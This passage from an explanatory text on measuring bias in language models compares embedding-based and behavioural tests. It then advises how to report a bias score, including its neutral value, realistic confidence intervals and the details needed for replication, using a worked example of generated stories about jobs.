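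Delobelle and colleagues recommend testing downstream tasks instead of using scores based directly on embeddings, although one such score, Tan and Celis's version of WEAT, correlated strongly with bias in predicting occupations in a comparison of only five models. Van der Wal and colleagues defend internal measures because they can help to locate the cause of a harmful output, and because nobody can test a general-purpose model in every application. Both arguments have merit, but the second holds only if internal scores predict behaviour in untested applications, and the evidence for that is poor. Lum and colleagues' results suggest that a behavioural test in one application may not predict behaviour in another either. The most useful test for a decision about a particular product is therefore one that closely resembles the product's use. Embedding measures are better suited to studying how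 a change to a model affected it internally.

### How to report a score

A report should first say which kind of bias it measures, because "gender bias" could mean that women rarely appear, that they appear only in certain jobs, or that a system makes more errors about them. Orgad and Belinkov also ask authors to state what harm a score is meant to indicate and how a fair system would behave.

Suppose a model writes 50 stories about each of 20 jobs, 10 stereotypically female and 10 stereotypically male. Of the 1,000 stories, 820 reveal the main character's gender, in equal numbers for the two kinds of job, and 574 of those (70 percent) match the stereotype. Readers need both totals, 1,000 and 820, because the share could change if the other 180 stories also revealed the character's gender.

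A report should also state the neutral value, which is 50 percent in this example and zero for a log ratio or a signed difference between cosines. Otherwise, a reader could mistake a fall from 50 to 30 percent for an improvement.

If all 820 stories were independent, the 95 percent interval would run from about 67 to 73 percent. But stories about the same job tend to resemble each other, and the 20 jobs are only a sample of all jobs. A more realistic interval would come from repeatedly drawing 20 jobs at random from the list, allowing repeats, and recalculating the share each time. For a comparison of training methods, the interval should also reflect variation across several training runs.

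Other researchers need enough detail to repeat the measurement. For generated text, they need the texts, the exact model version, the prompts, the length limit and the decoding settings, especially temperature. For an embedding measure, they need to know the encoder, the word lists or prototype sentences, any threshold, and whether the score keeps its sign.
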